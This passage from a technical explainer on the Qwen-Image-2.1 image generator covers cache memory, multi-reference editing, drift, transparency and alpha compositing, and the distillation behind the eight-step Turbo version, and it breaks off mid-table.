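The generator's size gives an estimate of H × d. A standard layer whose token vectors have w numbers has about 12w² parameters, so a generator with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers probably has a w of about 4,096. If H × d is also 4,096 and each value takes two bytes, the cache uses about half a megabyte per token. The ten smaller references in the example would then take 5.4 GB. Ten references as large as the target would take 21 GB, more than the 14 GB that the generator's parameters occupy at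 two bytes each.

The real figure could be much lower. *Nucleus-Image* has 16 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head and the cache shrinks to a quarter of the size. With the same design, Qwen-Image-2.1 would need 1.3 GB for the smaller references. The program could also scale large references down before the VAE compresses them.

Guidance increases the memory needed. The pass with the empty prompt has different text, so if the references attend to the text, their keys and values differ too, and the program has to keep two caches. This doesn't happen at the default settings in Diffusers, but Unsloth lists a guidance scale of 6 for another program, stable-diffusion.cpp.

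### Caches that approximate

In the first Qwen-Image, reference tokens attend to the target, so their keys and values change at each step. Developers have proposed storing and reusing them anyway, but the stored values would be slightly out of date at every later step unless developers also changed the model's attention.

Other methods accept such errors in return for speed. Hugging Face's *Caching methods* describes several that work with existing models:

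- Pyramid Attention Broadcast reuses the result of attention for one or more steps, because it often changes little between them. In Hugging Face's example, this happens only between 800 and 100 on a noise scale that runs from 1,000 down to 0, so the program does the full computation at the beginning and the end.
- First Block Cache runs only the first layer and checks how much its output has changed. If the change is below a threshold, the program skips the other layers and reuses the old results. A higher threshold saves more time but can make the picture worse.
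- TaylorSeer extrapolates from earlier steps. By default it computes the first three steps in full, then estimates the next five after each full computation. In a run of 40 steps, it would compute attention in full only about nine times.
- FasterCache reuses attention too, and also estimates the second pass for guidance, which it computes in full only every fifth step. That part has no use when guidance is off.

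These methods save work on the target, whereas Qwen's cache saves work only on the prompt and references, so a program could in principle use both. One difficulty is that the number of tokens drops from N + R to N after the first step. TaylorSeer used to crash when the shape of its data changed between steps, but Diffusers 0.41.0 fixed this, according to Releasebot.

### What the references can no longer do

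The mask also blocks a flow of information that could help with difficult edits. For example, the reference might be a photo of a woman facing the camera when the user wants her in profile. With full attention, the reference tokens can take in information about the new pose once the early steps have settled it. Their keys and values can then emphasize the details that matter most in profile, such as the jawline. In version 2.1, the reference's keys and values are the same at step 40 as at step 1, so they have to work for every possible pose.

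The target's queries still change at each step, so it can draw on different parts of the stored information as the picture takes shape. Each layer also supplies its own keys and values, which can represent the reference in different ways.

The order of the references may also matter, because the mask lets reference 2 attend to reference 1 but not the other way round. A jacket supplied after a photo of its wearer could therefore be represented differently from one supplied before it. If version 2.1's encoder works like 2.0's, its text vectors already contain information about the references, which partly makes up for the lost exchange between text and images.

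*HilbertA* (2025) speeds up the image generator FLUX.1-dev by limiting most image tokens to a nearby part of the picture and a small shared region, which reduces the comparisons within each step. Unlike Qwen's mask, it lets text tokens attend to the whole sequence, including the unfinished picture, to keep text and image in agreement. This suits FLUX.1-dev, which was trained with full attention and may depend on text tokens attending to the picture, while a generator trained with Qwen's mask can learn to work without this.

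How much the mask reduces quality is unknown. Measuring this would require training the same generator with and without the mask and comparing the two versions' edits, and Qwen does not appear to have published such a test.

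## Editing with reference images and marked regions

To edit a picture, Qwen-Image-2.1 generates a complete new one, including the parts the user wants to keep, with the old one as an extra input. Generating and editing are therefore the same task with different inputs:

p(y | c, x_1, …, x_n)

This is the probability of a picture y, given the prompt c and the input pictures x_1 to x_n. The model generates a picture from text alone when n = 0, edits a picture when n = 1, and combines pictures when n is from 2 to 10. In Diffusers, a single component, QwenImage21Pipeline, handles all these cases.

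Each training example consists of an input picture, an instruction and the finished edit, and the generator learns from these examples what to keep. If the instruction concerns only a car, the street looks the same in both pictures, so the generator lowers its error by copying the street.

An older method is to redraw a picture, which Unsloth offers in its program as "Transform", separately from "Edit". The user has to describe the complete result, not just the change. Programs usually redraw a picture by mixing its latent with noise and starting partway through the denoising. At t = 0.6, for example, the start is:

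x_0.6 = 0.4 x_0 + 0.6 e

The remaining 40% of the original preserves the rough layout. Raising t allows bigger changes but loses faces and lettering. Editing by instruction avoids this trade-off because generation starts from pure noise and the clean original stays available at every step. When 2.1 launched, Unsloth's program supported only text-to-image generation with the model, but it now supports editing too.

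### How an input picture reaches the generator

Qwen-Image-Edit passes an input picture through the encoder to capture its meaning and through the VAE to capture its appearance (Qwen, 2025). Turning a photo of a dog into a cartoon depends more on meaning, because nearly every pixel changes but the result should still be recognizable as that dog. Removing a stain from a shirt depends more on appearance, because nearly every pixel should stay the same.

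Qwen-Image-2.1 keeps the VAE route, since its reference tokens come from the VAE's latents. It probably also keeps the encoder route, at least indirectly through the text vectors, as in version 2.0. Qwen again chose a vision-language model as the encoder, although a text-only model would be enough if the encoder only had to process prompts.

The encoder route matters most when there are several input pictures. With a prompt such as "the lamp from Image 3 beside the sofa from Image 1", a generator without this route would have to match the words to the right pictures using the latents alone.

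### Combining up to ten pictures

Qwen's examples for 2.1 include six portraits combined into a group photograph, five inputs used for a virtual try-on and ten furnishings arranged in a room. For the group photograph, the model has to keep the six faces distinct while giving them the same lighting. In the try-on, it has to fit the clothes to the wearer's pose without changing their cut or pattern. For the room, it has to judge the furnishings' relative sizes, because a lamp and a sofa may each fill the frame of their own photo.

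Ten input images is a large increase over Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which worked best with one to three. Qwen created that model by further training its existing editing model on images joined together. It listed pairs such as two people, or a person and a product, as typical uses.

A prompt can refer to the reference images by number. *AutoRef* (2026), a study of ways to improve multi-reference generation, has a sample prompt that includes "the woman in Image 1", "the dove in Image 3" and "the cat in Image 4". Three of the five subjects are women, so "the woman" alone would be ambiguous. The study used this prompt with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the successor to 2509, but naming both the subject and its image number is a sensible way to start with 2.1 too.

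*MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 2,390 cases, found that models were relatively good at putting recognizable people or objects from multiple reference images into one scene. They had more trouble transferring a fine attribute from one picture to another, changing infographics, and working out a result that the prompt did not state explicitly. Even when models followed the instructions, they sometimes changed things they should have left alone.

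### Marking the part to change

Version 2.1 accepts circles, brushed marks and separate masks to show which object the user means. Words are enough if there is only one object of its kind, but in a photo of a crowded shelf, marking a jar is simpler than describing it as "the third jar from the left, second row", which is easy to get wrong.

A coloured circle suits an object with a clear outline. The user draws it on the picture and refers to it in the prompt, for example "remove the jar in the red circle". The jar remains visible. Circles in different colours can distinguish several objects in one request.

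Brushing over an area works well for a region without an outline, such as the part of a bare wall where a window should go. The paint hides what is underneath, but this matters little if the edit replaces it.

Marking a region by painting over it causes a problem when the user wants to keep some of the hidden content. For example, if paint covers an embroidered jacket that should change from blue to green, the generator can't copy the embroidery and has to generate a new pattern. A mask avoids this problem because it is a separate image of the same size, typically white where the edit should go and black elsewhere. The original picture stays intact, so the generator receives both the location of the edit and the embroidery.

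Marks can indicate an edit as well as a location. In *Qwen-Image 2.1 Move*, a small web app by linoyts, the user draws a red box around an object and a green box where it should go. The app uses the Turbo version to move and resize the object, without a LoRA (a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task).

Marks drawn on a picture to guide an edit should not appear in the result. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for instructions given as images, measures this with its "Visual Instruction Cleanliness" score. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's score fell as the number of such instructions increased, though some other models' scores rose.

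A mask given to the generator as an input shows where to make the change, but does not by itself prevent changes elsewhere. A program can enforce the boundary afterwards by combining the two pictures:

result = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

The mask value m is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, so every pixel outside comes directly from the original. Values between 0 and 1 along the edge soften the transition. This method works for putting a new label on a bottle, but less well for adding a lamp, because the lamp should also light parts of the room outside the mask.

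### Faces, products and page layouts

Alibaba's announcement of paid access said version 2.1 edits people and products more consistently. 杨 reported that it better preserves the features that identify a face, and keeps a product's text, texture and shape "as far as possible". The claim about products is weaker, and it came without error rates.

Product text is difficult because the generator has to redraw it from a compressed reference. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a label that fills a fifth of the width of a 1,024-pixel-wide photo is about six tokens wide, and several lines of small print may share one token. Any wrong character on a medicine box is an error, whereas a slightly altered face can still look like the same person.

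Text was also a weak point for the earlier Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 in tests. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) tested it on edits with multiple reference images, and it scored 2.30 for text editing, its lowest score in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 3.99 for text editing.

Qwen's examples for 2.1 also include a panorama, an infographic and a storyboard. In a storyboard, a character has to look the same in every panel. An infographic needs words and numbers that are correct as well as legible. The examples show that 2.1 can produce such layouts, but Qwen selected these images, so a user may need several attempts to get a comparable result.

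The wording of the instruction can affect stability too. Qwen observed that results from its 2025 editing model could be unstable unless another model rewrote the prompt first, and strongly recommended this step. Unsloth offers a prompt enhancer for two other image models in its program but lists none for 2.1.

### Shifted pixels

An edit can slightly move or resize parts of the picture that the user didn't ask to change. For example, replacing the sky may shift the houses below by a few pixels. This is hard to notice in the edited picture alone but obvious when someone switches between it and the original or places part of one over the other. Users have written a tool to correct such shifts.

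Resizing is one possible cause. Both sides of an image should be divisible by 32, but the height of a 1,920 by 1,080 photo isn't. If a program stretches the height to 1,088, details near the bottom move by up to 8 pixels. Cropping the photo to a permitted size beforehand and requesting the same output size avoids this.

The generator can also cause a shift. It redraws the houses from the reference and has to learn to put them in exactly the same place. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 3-pixel shift is less than a tenth of a token's width.

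A shift also causes a problem for the mask formula above. If the edited region is 3 pixels too far left, lines that cross the boundary will have a visible break, so the program has to align the pictures before it combines them.

*MT Forcing* (2026) measured how far matching points moved over eight successive edits. With the image model SenseNova-U1.5, they moved 6.34 pixels on average. Further training for repeated editing reduced this to 0.74 pixels, so a model can redraw the whole picture without large shifts.

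### Drift over successive edits

People often edit in rounds: first the wall colour, then the curtains, then the lamp. Each round uses the previous output as its input, so small errors can accumulate. The VAE alone adds some. For general pictures, the VAE of version 2.0 has a PSNR of 33.42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 5.4 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. If each round added an independent error of this size, the total after k rounds would be:

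5.4 × √k

After eight rounds it would be about 15, or 24.4 decibels. The total may be smaller, because a picture that has already been through the VAE can lose less the next time. It may be larger if every round changes the picture in the same way, for example by slightly increasing the contrast. The generator also adds its own errors.

Drift affects many current models. In *MTEdit* (2026), most of the systems compared, including closed ones, lost visual quality over eight edits, and some produced obvious artifacts in the sky by the end. The SenseNova models in *MT Forcing* produced oversaturated light, harsh textures and speckled snow. SenseNova-U1.5's score for resistance to drift fell from 4.09 to 3.03, but stayed between 4.20 and 4.35 after the additional training.

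*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) attributes the decline to a mismatch between training and use. Editing models train on clean pictures, but from the second round onwards they receive their own slightly flawed output. The paper's remedy is to train the model on its own results. It also describes a method that needs no training, in which a program finds the pixels that barely changed in each round and restores them from the previous picture. This can reduce drift when the edits are local. The paper's test set has 100 sessions of ten edits each.

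According to *ACEdit* (2026), models can maintain quality over a long series of edits if each edit replaces the subject and background, because there is little old detail to preserve. Drift is worse when the same content, such as a face or a product, has to be preserved through many edits.

*ACEdit* trains a model on its own series of edits, with a teacher that works from the clean original and all the instructions so far. Users can do something similar by hand if they return to the original picture and put all the instructions in one prompt, instead of editing the latest output. The picture then goes through the model only once, but the model is more likely to miss a change when the list is long.

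Qwen was already working on the problem in 2025, and listed less drift and better character consistency among the improvements in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Alibaba does not separate single edits from repeated ones in its claims about consistency, so it is unclear how much further 2.1 reduces drift.

### Mixed-up identities

With several similar references, the generator may give one person another's face or blend two of them. The attention formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch of the unfinished picture belongs to one person's face, and that each reference has a single token. If the correct reference scores g points higher than each of the others, its share of the attention among n references is:

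e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

| References | Share of the correct one, g = 2 | Share of the correct one, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 99% |
| 6 | 60% | 97% |
| 10 | 45% | 94% |

The smaller gap might represent similar faces and the larger one different kinds of furniture. With a gap of 2 and ten references, more than half of the attention goes to the wrong references. These shares are not error rates, because a real generator has many tokens per reference and many layers that can correct mistakes. But they may help explain why six portraits could be harder to combine than ten furnishings.

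In *AutoRef*, the earlier Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 did much worse with five references than with four. The study also tested a program that had the generator make several drafts, checked them and returned one. An automatic evaluator scored the results from 1 to 10:

| References | Model alone | With drafts and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.06 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 5.69 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.87 |

With five references, all three of 2511's drafts failed the basic check in 87 of 96 tasks, leaving no acceptable picture to choose. The same happened in only 9 of 96 tasks with FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, which has just 4 billion parameters. A small model can therefore avoid most of these failures, and 2.1 won't necessarily fail as often as 2511 did.

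*VIF-Bench* found that open-weight models scored not far below closed ones at matching a single reference. With five or more references, the open-weight models' scores fell almost to the bottom of the scale, while the closed models' scores declined only moderately. Overall picture quality collapsed only for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, so the other models could produce a good-looking picture of the wrong person.

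*AutoRef* suggests reducing the number of references the generator has to combine at once. A user with ten furnishings could start with three, then add two at a time to the result. This takes five edits instead of one, and the first three furnishings go through all five, so they may drift.

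## Generating and editing transparent images

A user can also furnish a room one piece at a time without drift by generating each piece on a transparent background and layering the images in a design program. Because the pieces are in separate files, they can't affect each other, including through light and shadow, so this method suits stickers, logos and page layouts better than realistic interiors.

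### The alpha channel

Besides the three colour values per pixel, a transparent picture (RGBA) has a fourth value, alpha, which gives the pixel's opacity from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. Files usually store it as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an alpha of 0.4 becomes 102. To put the picture on a new background, a program mixes two colours at every pixel:

C = aF + (1 − a)B

F is the colour of the foreground, B the colour of the background, a the alpha value and C the visible result.

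Suppose a strand of dark brown hair, with RGB values of (60, 40, 30), covers 40% of a pixel in a photo, and pale blue sky, with values of (180, 210, 240), fills the rest. The pixel's red value is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 180 = 132, and its full colour is (132, 142, 156), a greyish blue that matches neither the hair nor the sky.

Now the user wants to cut the person out and place them on a nearly black background of (20, 20, 20). A simple program treats each pixel as either person or sky. If it keeps this one, a pale dot appears at the edge of the hair, and many such dots form the familiar light fringe. If it drops the pixel, the strand looks chopped off. Better programs estimate alpha, but the sky's colour remains in the pixel unless they remove that too:

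| What the program keeps | Pixel on the dark background |
|---|---|
| The photo's colour, fully opaque | (132, 142, 156) |
| The photo's colour, with the correct alpha of 0.4 | (65, 69, 74) |
| The hair's own colour, with the correct alpha of 0.4 | (36, 28, 24) |

Only the last row is right, but a finished photo doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. The formula gives three equations per pixel, one for each colour value, but there are seven unknowns: alpha, three values for F and three for B. Even with a known background, four unknowns remain. A small error in alpha also has a large effect on the recovered colour, so using 0.3 instead of 0.4 gives the hair a red value of 20 instead of 60.

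A model that generates alpha directly can avoid the problem because it produces the hair's colour and opacity together, with no sky to remove. But if its training pictures were cut out carelessly, it can learn to reproduce the fringes.

Glass is harder to represent. A single alpha value dims the background's red, green and blue equally, whereas green glass lets through more green light than red. RGBA also can't record how a wine glass bends the view behind it, so a transparent picture of a glass that looks convincing on a plain background can look wrong in front of a striped curtain.

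### How Qwen-Image-Layered splits a picture

Nine months before version 2.1, Qwen released a separate model for transparency. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen-Image-Layered*, describe how it splits a flat picture into a stack of RGBA layers, such as a background, a person and a title. The user can ask for three layers or eight, for example, and split any of them again, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image-Layered Released* (2025). Stacking the layers from the bottom up should reproduce the original:

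C_i = a_i F_i + (1 − a_i) C_(i−1)

Here C_i is the picture after i layers, and C_0 is black. Moving or recolouring one layer doesn't change the pixels of the others.

The first Qwen-Image's VAE handled only three colour values, so the team widened its first and last layers to include a fourth value, alpha, which records opacity. At the start, the new input weights were zero and the new output was fixed at 1, so the widened VAE treated every picture as fully opaque and reproduced colours as well as before. The team then trained it on both ordinary and transparent pictures, setting alpha to 1 throughout the ordinary ones. An earlier system used separate VAEs for the flat input and the transparent layers, so its generator had to work with two different kinds of latent.

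The generator processes the prompt, the flat picture and all the layers in one sequence. Each layer's tokens carry its number in the stack, counting from 0, and the flat picture's tokens carry −1. Splitting a picture into layers takes much more computation than generating one picture. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a layer has 4,096 tokens if each covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in the first Qwen-Image. Eight layers and the flat picture then have 36,864 tokens, so attention compares 81 times as many pairs of image tokens as for a single picture.

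Layered pictures are scarce, so the team collected Photoshop files, in which designers had already separated the elements. It discarded layers that had anomalies, such as blurred faces, or that did not affect the finished picture. Some files had hundreds of layers, and the team merged layers that did not overlap. A vision-language model then wrote a caption for each finished picture.

Training had three stages:

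1. In the first 500,000 updates, the generator learned to make ordinary and transparent pictures from text.
2. In the next 400,000, it learned to make a whole stack from text, together with the flat picture that the stack produces.
3. In the last 400,000, it received a flat picture and learned to split it. The stacks had up to 20 layers.

### How well the layers matched

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on Crello, a collection of graphic designs with known layers. They measured the colour error and the overlap between predicted and true alpha, where 1 is perfect. Because a picture can be split into layers in several sensible ways, they also scored the results after merging up to five neighbouring layers. LayerD, the strongest competing method in the test, repeatedly removes the top layer and fills in what was behind it.

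| Model | Colour error, no merging | Alpha overlap, no merging | Alpha overlap, up to five merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerD | 0.0709 | 0.7520 | 0.8650 |
| Layered without its three main changes | 0.2809 | 0.3725 | 0.6031 |
| With layer numbers | 0.1894 | 0.5844 | 0.7984 |
| With layer numbers and the shared VAE | 0.1649 | 0.6504 | 0.8310 |
| Complete model, with staged training | 0.0594 | 0.8705 | 0.9160 |

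Training in stages reduced the colour error the most. Without it, the error was more than twice LayerD's. Before the test, the team also trained the model further on Crello's training set, because Crello's designs differ from the team's Photoshop files. The scores may therefore be better than a user would get with other kinds of pictures.

A high overlap score is weak evidence that the alpha values in hair are accurate. In a solid square of 500 by 500 pixels with a soft edge two pixels wide, about 4,000 of the 250,000 pixels are in the edge. If alpha were wrong by 0.5 at every one of them, the overlap would still be around 0.99.

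In a second test, the VAE alone compressed and reconstructed transparent pictures from AIM-500, a collection for testing cut-outs, and the team compared the results on a solid background. The PSNR was 38.8 decibels, against 36.9 for the best version of the rival AlphaVAE. These correspond to typical errors of 2.9 and 3.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. Errors this small limit the damage the VAE does to edges, but the generator still has to produce the edges correctly.

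The paper also compares edits made using Layered with those of Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which had trouble moving and resizing objects and shifted pixels elsewhere in the image. The comparison gives Layered an advantage, because people edited its layers by hand while the other model had to follow written instructions. Layered only separates an image into layers, so the user still needs a design program or another model to edit them.

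### Transparency in the general model

Qwen-Image-2.1 can generate both ordinary and transparent images without a separate model. The user chooses between them in the prompt, and the model may ignore a request for transparency just as it may ignore any other part of a prompt. Image models without an alpha channel sometimes respond to "transparent background" by drawing the grey-and-white checkerboard that design programs use to show transparency.

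OpenAI uses a separate setting for transparency instead. It added support for transparent PNG files to GPT-Image-2 a month before 2.1 came out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI旗下GPT-Image-2模型现支持生成透明背景图像* (2026). Developers set the "background" parameter to "transparent", and OpenAI advises them not to describe the background in the prompt. A setting is more convenient for a shop that produces thousands of product pictures automatically, because transparency doesn't depend on the wording of each prompt. With 2.1, the shop's program has to add the request to every prompt and check the results.

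Qwen does not appear to have explained how 2.1 represents alpha internally, but the first training stage of Layered shows one way to do it. A single model can treat ordinary pictures as RGBA pictures with an alpha of 1 everywhere, and learn to generate both kinds from captions. This need not slow generation. In Layered, adding the alpha channel changed only the outermost layers of the VAE, so a single transparent picture had no more tokens than an ordinary one.

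### Uses for transparent output

Qwen lists four uses for transparency in 2.1, and they differ in difficulty.

The simplest approach is to generate several elements on one transparent background, such as a sheet of stickers. Where the elements don't touch, the gaps between them have an alpha of 0, so a program can separate them automatically. If two stickers overlap, the covered part of the lower one is missing from the picture.

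Qwen-Image-2.1 can also edit a transparent image and keep its background transparent, for example to change the colour of a mascot's hat. To do this, the program has to pass the alpha channel to the model. If it first puts the mascot on a white background, the edge pixels mix with white, and the model has to undo that mixing, as in the hair example.

Editing text inside a layer is useful for translating a poster. The designer exports the layer with the headline, has Qwen-Image-2.1 replace the words, and puts the result back over the artwork, so the rest of the poster cannot change. The new layer needs the same size and position as the old one, because a shift of a few pixels could misalign the headline.

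Extracting a subject from a photograph is the hardest of the four because the photo has no alpha channel, so the model has to estimate the opacity and original colours at every soft edge. The model also redraws the subject, so a face or the small print on a bottle may change. An ordinary cutout program copies the pixels, which keeps these details intact, but it may leave fringes.

A user can combine the two approaches if the extracted subject lines up with the photo. Where the model's alpha is 1, the program takes the colour from the photo, and everywhere else it takes the model's colour:

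F = F_photo if a = 1, otherwise F_model

This preserves the face and the label, and uses the model's colours only for the soft edges. Hair in front of a solid part of the subject also counts as solid, so it comes from the photo.

### Code and file formats

The release notes reprinted by Releasebot list "native RGBA output" as a feature of Qwen-Image-2.1 in Diffusers and don't mention a separate component for transparent images. The sample code on Qwen's page for Turbo passes only a prompt to the model, using `pipe(prompt)`. Users have to request a transparent background in the prompt.

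Diffusers normally returns pictures as image objects for Pillow, a Python library, which can save RGBA pictures as PNG or WebP files. JPEG has no alpha channel. If a program drops the channel to save a JPEG, any colours stored in the invisible pixels appear, often as odd patches around the subject. Putting the picture on a chosen background first avoids this. A program can check whether the model has returned any transparency by finding the lowest alpha value. If it is 255, every pixel is opaque.

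Other software needs its own support for the fourth value, alpha. Unsloth's page for the compressed version has instructions for transparent images, but both the separately downloaded VAE and the program that runs the model have to preserve alpha.

### What 2.1 leaves to Layered

Neither Qwen's list of uses nor the Diffusers release notes mention splitting a picture into a full stack of layers, so users who need one still have a reason to download Layered. They could instead use 2.1 to extract each element and then remove them all to get the background, which takes four runs for a poster with three elements. Layered generates all the layers together, with attention between them, so each layer can depend on the others. Without that connection, two elements extracted in separate runs may both include the same shadow, which would then be too dark in the reassembled poster.

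Layered can also make a stack of layers from text in two ways. It can generate the layers directly, or split a picture made by the first Qwen-Image. In the paper's Halloween example, splitting produced the better-looking picture. A user could also try splitting a flat picture from 2.1, though the paper's tests used only pictures from the first Qwen-Image.

Qwen does not appear to have published any measurement of alpha quality for 2.1, and Layered's scores don't apply to it because 2.1 uses a different generator and a newer VAE. Users can check for fringes by placing a result on black, which shows leftover sky, on white, which shows leftover shadow, and on a strong colour such as magenta.

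## The eight-step Turbo version

Qwen released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo on 9 October 2026, 19 days after the base model. Its generator has the same design and 7 billion parameters as the base model's, but needs only 8 denoising steps per picture, compared with the base model's default of 40. Furnishing a room in five rounds of edits therefore takes 40 passes through the generator instead of 200. Turbo can generate and edit pictures at 2K, and runs in the same Diffusers component as the base model. Qwen published it under a research licence, on a page that also has a section on transparent images.

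Qwen saved a step schedule with the weights, which lists the noise levels at which the generator runs. The base model can work with many schedules because flow matching trains it on the whole range of noise levels. A few-step model usually works best at the levels used in its training, so running Turbo for 40 steps would not turn it into the base model and could make the pictures worse.

Alibaba's paid Turbo and Pro services, which opened on 11 October on its Qianwen AI platform, let developers use the model without running it themselves. The report by 杨 gives no prices, and neither it nor 钛媒体's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* explains how Pro differs from Turbo or from the downloadable base model. Both reports mention downloadable weights for Turbo but not for Pro, so Pro may be available only as a service. Its name suggests better pictures, but it is unclear whether Pro has a larger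 generator, more steps or a prompt enhancer.

### Why eight ordinary steps are too few

Running the base model for 8 steps would lose fine detail, mainly in the last step. With 40 equal steps, the last one starts at t = 1/40, when the latent is 2.5% noise. With 8, it starts at t = 1/8, when the latent is 12.5% noise. In either case, the last step has to remove all the remaining noise at once, so the result is the generator's best estimate of the clean latent:

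x_0 = x_t − t × v

Like the first prediction from pure noise, this estimate is an average, so it loses details that the noise still hides. Suppose a faint skin texture makes one latent value 0.85 in half of the possible pictures and 0.75 in the other half. If the true value is 0.85 and the noise at this position happens to be 0, the ideal estimate is:

0.8 + 0.05 × tanh(0.05² / s²)

Here s = t / (1 − t) is the strength of the noise relative to the image. It is 1/7 with 8 steps and 1/39 with 40. The estimate is 0.806 with 8 steps, almost the plain average of 0.80, so most of the texture disappears. With 40 steps, the estimate is 0.850. A schedule with smaller steps at the end would preserve more texture, but the earlier steps would have to be larger.

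Large early steps can distort the picture. The program moves in a straight line at each step while the ideal path bends, so it can arrive at a latent that doesn't match any plausible picture mixed with noise. The generator wasn't trained on such latents, so its next prediction is less reliable. A hand might end up between two poses, with a doubled outline or an extra finger.

### Matching the teacher's path

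In distillation, a model called the student learns from the teacher. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher, so it has the same number of parameters.

The most direct method is to train the student on the teacher's path. In the earlier example with the two possible values +1 and −1, a two-step student can learn from the four-step path (0.60, 0.45, 0.37, 0.49, 1.00). Its first step should go from 0.60 to 0.37, which requires a velocity of (0.60 − 0.37) / 0.5 = 0.46. The second should go from 0.37 to 1.00, which requires −1.26. The loss is the squared difference between the student's prediction and this average velocity:

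loss = (v_student − (x_t − x_(t−d)) / d)²

Here d is the length of the student's step, and x_(t−d) is the point the teacher reaches after several smaller steps. If the teacher takes 40 steps and the student takes 8, each student step has to replace five teacher steps. Developers can also reduce the number of steps in rounds, for example by halving it each time.

This method can still produce soft pictures, because two nearly identical latents can lead to different pictures, and a student model that can't tell them apart well enough will predict something in between.

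### Consistency training

Every point on a path leads to the same picture, so consistency training teaches the student to give the same answer at every point. In the example, that answer should be 1.00, whether the student is given 0.60 at t = 1, 0.45 at t = 0.75, or any later point.

Training takes two neighbouring points on a path and adjusts the student so that its output for the noisier point matches its output for the cleaner one. At t = 0, the correct output is the latent itself. Training gradually extends correct outputs from there to noisier points, but it can spread errors in the same way.

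A trained student can produce a picture in one step. For better quality, the program can add a smaller amount of noise to the result and run the student again, repeating this for the chosen number of steps.

### Distribution matching

With distribution matching, the student doesn't have to reproduce the picture that the teacher would make from the same noise. Its pictures only have to be of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as the teacher's. Training repeats four operations:

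1. The student makes a picture x_θ from random noise and a prompt c.
2. The program mixes the picture with new noise ξ, giving x_t = (1 − t) x_θ + t ξ.
3. The teacher and an additional network, which keeps training on the student's pictures, each compute a score for this mixture. The score is the direction in which x_t would become more probable, according to the teacher for s_real and the additional network for s_fake.
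4. The program uses the difference between the scores to adjust the student.

The gradient of the loss, which determines this adjustment, is:

∇ℓ = E[(s_fake(x_t, t, c) − s_real(x_t, t, c)) ∇x_θ]

E is the average over prompts, noise and noise levels, and ∇x_θ describes how the picture changes with the student's parameters. A flow-matching generator predicts a velocity, but the program can convert this to a score:

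s = −(x_t + (1 − t) v) / t

For example, suppose a single value x_t is 0.2 at t = 0.5. If the teacher predicts a velocity of −1.2, its score is 0.8. If the additional network predicts −0.9, its score is 0.5. The difference s_fake − s_real is −0.3, and because training moves against the gradient, it raises the student's value. Once the two networks' predictions match everywhere, the adjustment is zero.

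Distribution matching avoids much of the blur, because a blurred picture is improbable under the teacher even when it is the average of many good ones. However, the formula averages only over pictures the student makes. If the student stops making portraits in profile, for example, little in the training will bring them back.

### How Qwen cut version 2.0 to four steps

Qwen had already distilled version 2.0 from 40 steps to 4 using distribution matching. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the team chose this method because it had been stable in training and worked on different kinds of image model. Researchers had tested most distillation methods mainly on ImageNet, where a model generates pictures by category, so it was unclear how well those methods would work with written prompts or edits.

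The report evaluates the four-step student with pairs of pictures rather than scores. The pairs include portraits, landscapes and natural scenes, and Qwen judged the student's pictures comparable to those made in 40 steps. Qwen named text rendering as one of the abilities that are hard to preserve with so few steps, but it didn't mention text or editing when describing the pairs.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of distillation. The student was distilled from the base version of 2.0, which had not been through reinforcement learning, while the 40-step pictures came from the version that had.

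### What is known about Turbo's training

Qwen does not appear to have disclosed how it trained Turbo. 杨's account of the announcement covers the 7B design, the 8 steps and the image size, but not the training method. gen-ai.news attributes the speed to step distillation, and *eDMD* (2026), a paper on four-step image models, also calls Turbo the "official 8-step distillation". Turbo is very likely distilled, since its generator is the same size as the regular version's and ordinary sampling in 8 steps would work poorly.

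Distribution matching is the most likely method because Qwen used it for 2.0, but this is an inference. It is unclear whether the team used real pictures or reinforcement learning in the process, or why it chose eight steps after reaching four with the previous version.

### How much time Turbo saves

Turbo makes a fifth as many passes through the generator, but the saving is smaller with many reference images because the first step still processes them in full. In the table, N is again the number of tokens in the new picture, and both models use the key-value cache.

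| Input | Base model, 40 steps | Turbo, 8 steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no references | 40N | 8N | 5.0 times |
| One reference as large as the new picture | 41N | 9N | 4.6 times |
| Ten references with a quarter of its pixels | 42.5N | 10.5N | 4.0 times |
| Ten references as large as the new picture | 50N | 18N | 2.8 times |

The encoder still has to process the prompt, and the VAE still has to compress the references and decode the result. Distillation doesn't shorten this work. If it takes F seconds and each denoising step takes g seconds, the total for S steps is:

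F + S × g

Martindale reported that the base model makes a picture in under 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. Assuming it takes exactly 30 seconds, with 3 spent on encoding and decoding, the 40 steps take 27 seconds. Turbo's 8 steps would then take 5.4 seconds, for a total of 8.4, making it about 3.6 times as fast. There appear to be no published timings of both models on the same machine with the same settings.

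The saving could be larger for a user who runs the base model with guidance, because guidance doubles the base model's passes to 80 and distilled models often run without it. In *Phased DMD* (2025), for example, the 40-step teacher has a guidance scale of 4, while the four-step students have a scale of 1, which needs no second pass.

### Picture quality

*eDMD* compares images from the base Qwen-Image-2.1 at 40 steps, from Turbo and from the paper's own four-step students, all made with the same expanded prompt and random seed. This makes differences in texture or composition easier to spot, but a few rows of images can't show how often Turbo makes mistakes. Qwen does not appear to have published scores for both models on the same set of prompts.

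Another company's model gives some indication of what can go wrong. Baidu's ERNIE-Image typically takes 50 steps, and its Turbo version takes 8, after distribution matching and reinforcement learning. *ERNIE Image Turbo* lists both models' scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the objects and properties in the prompt:

| Test, without a prompt enhancer | ERNIE-Image | ERNIE-Image-Turbo |
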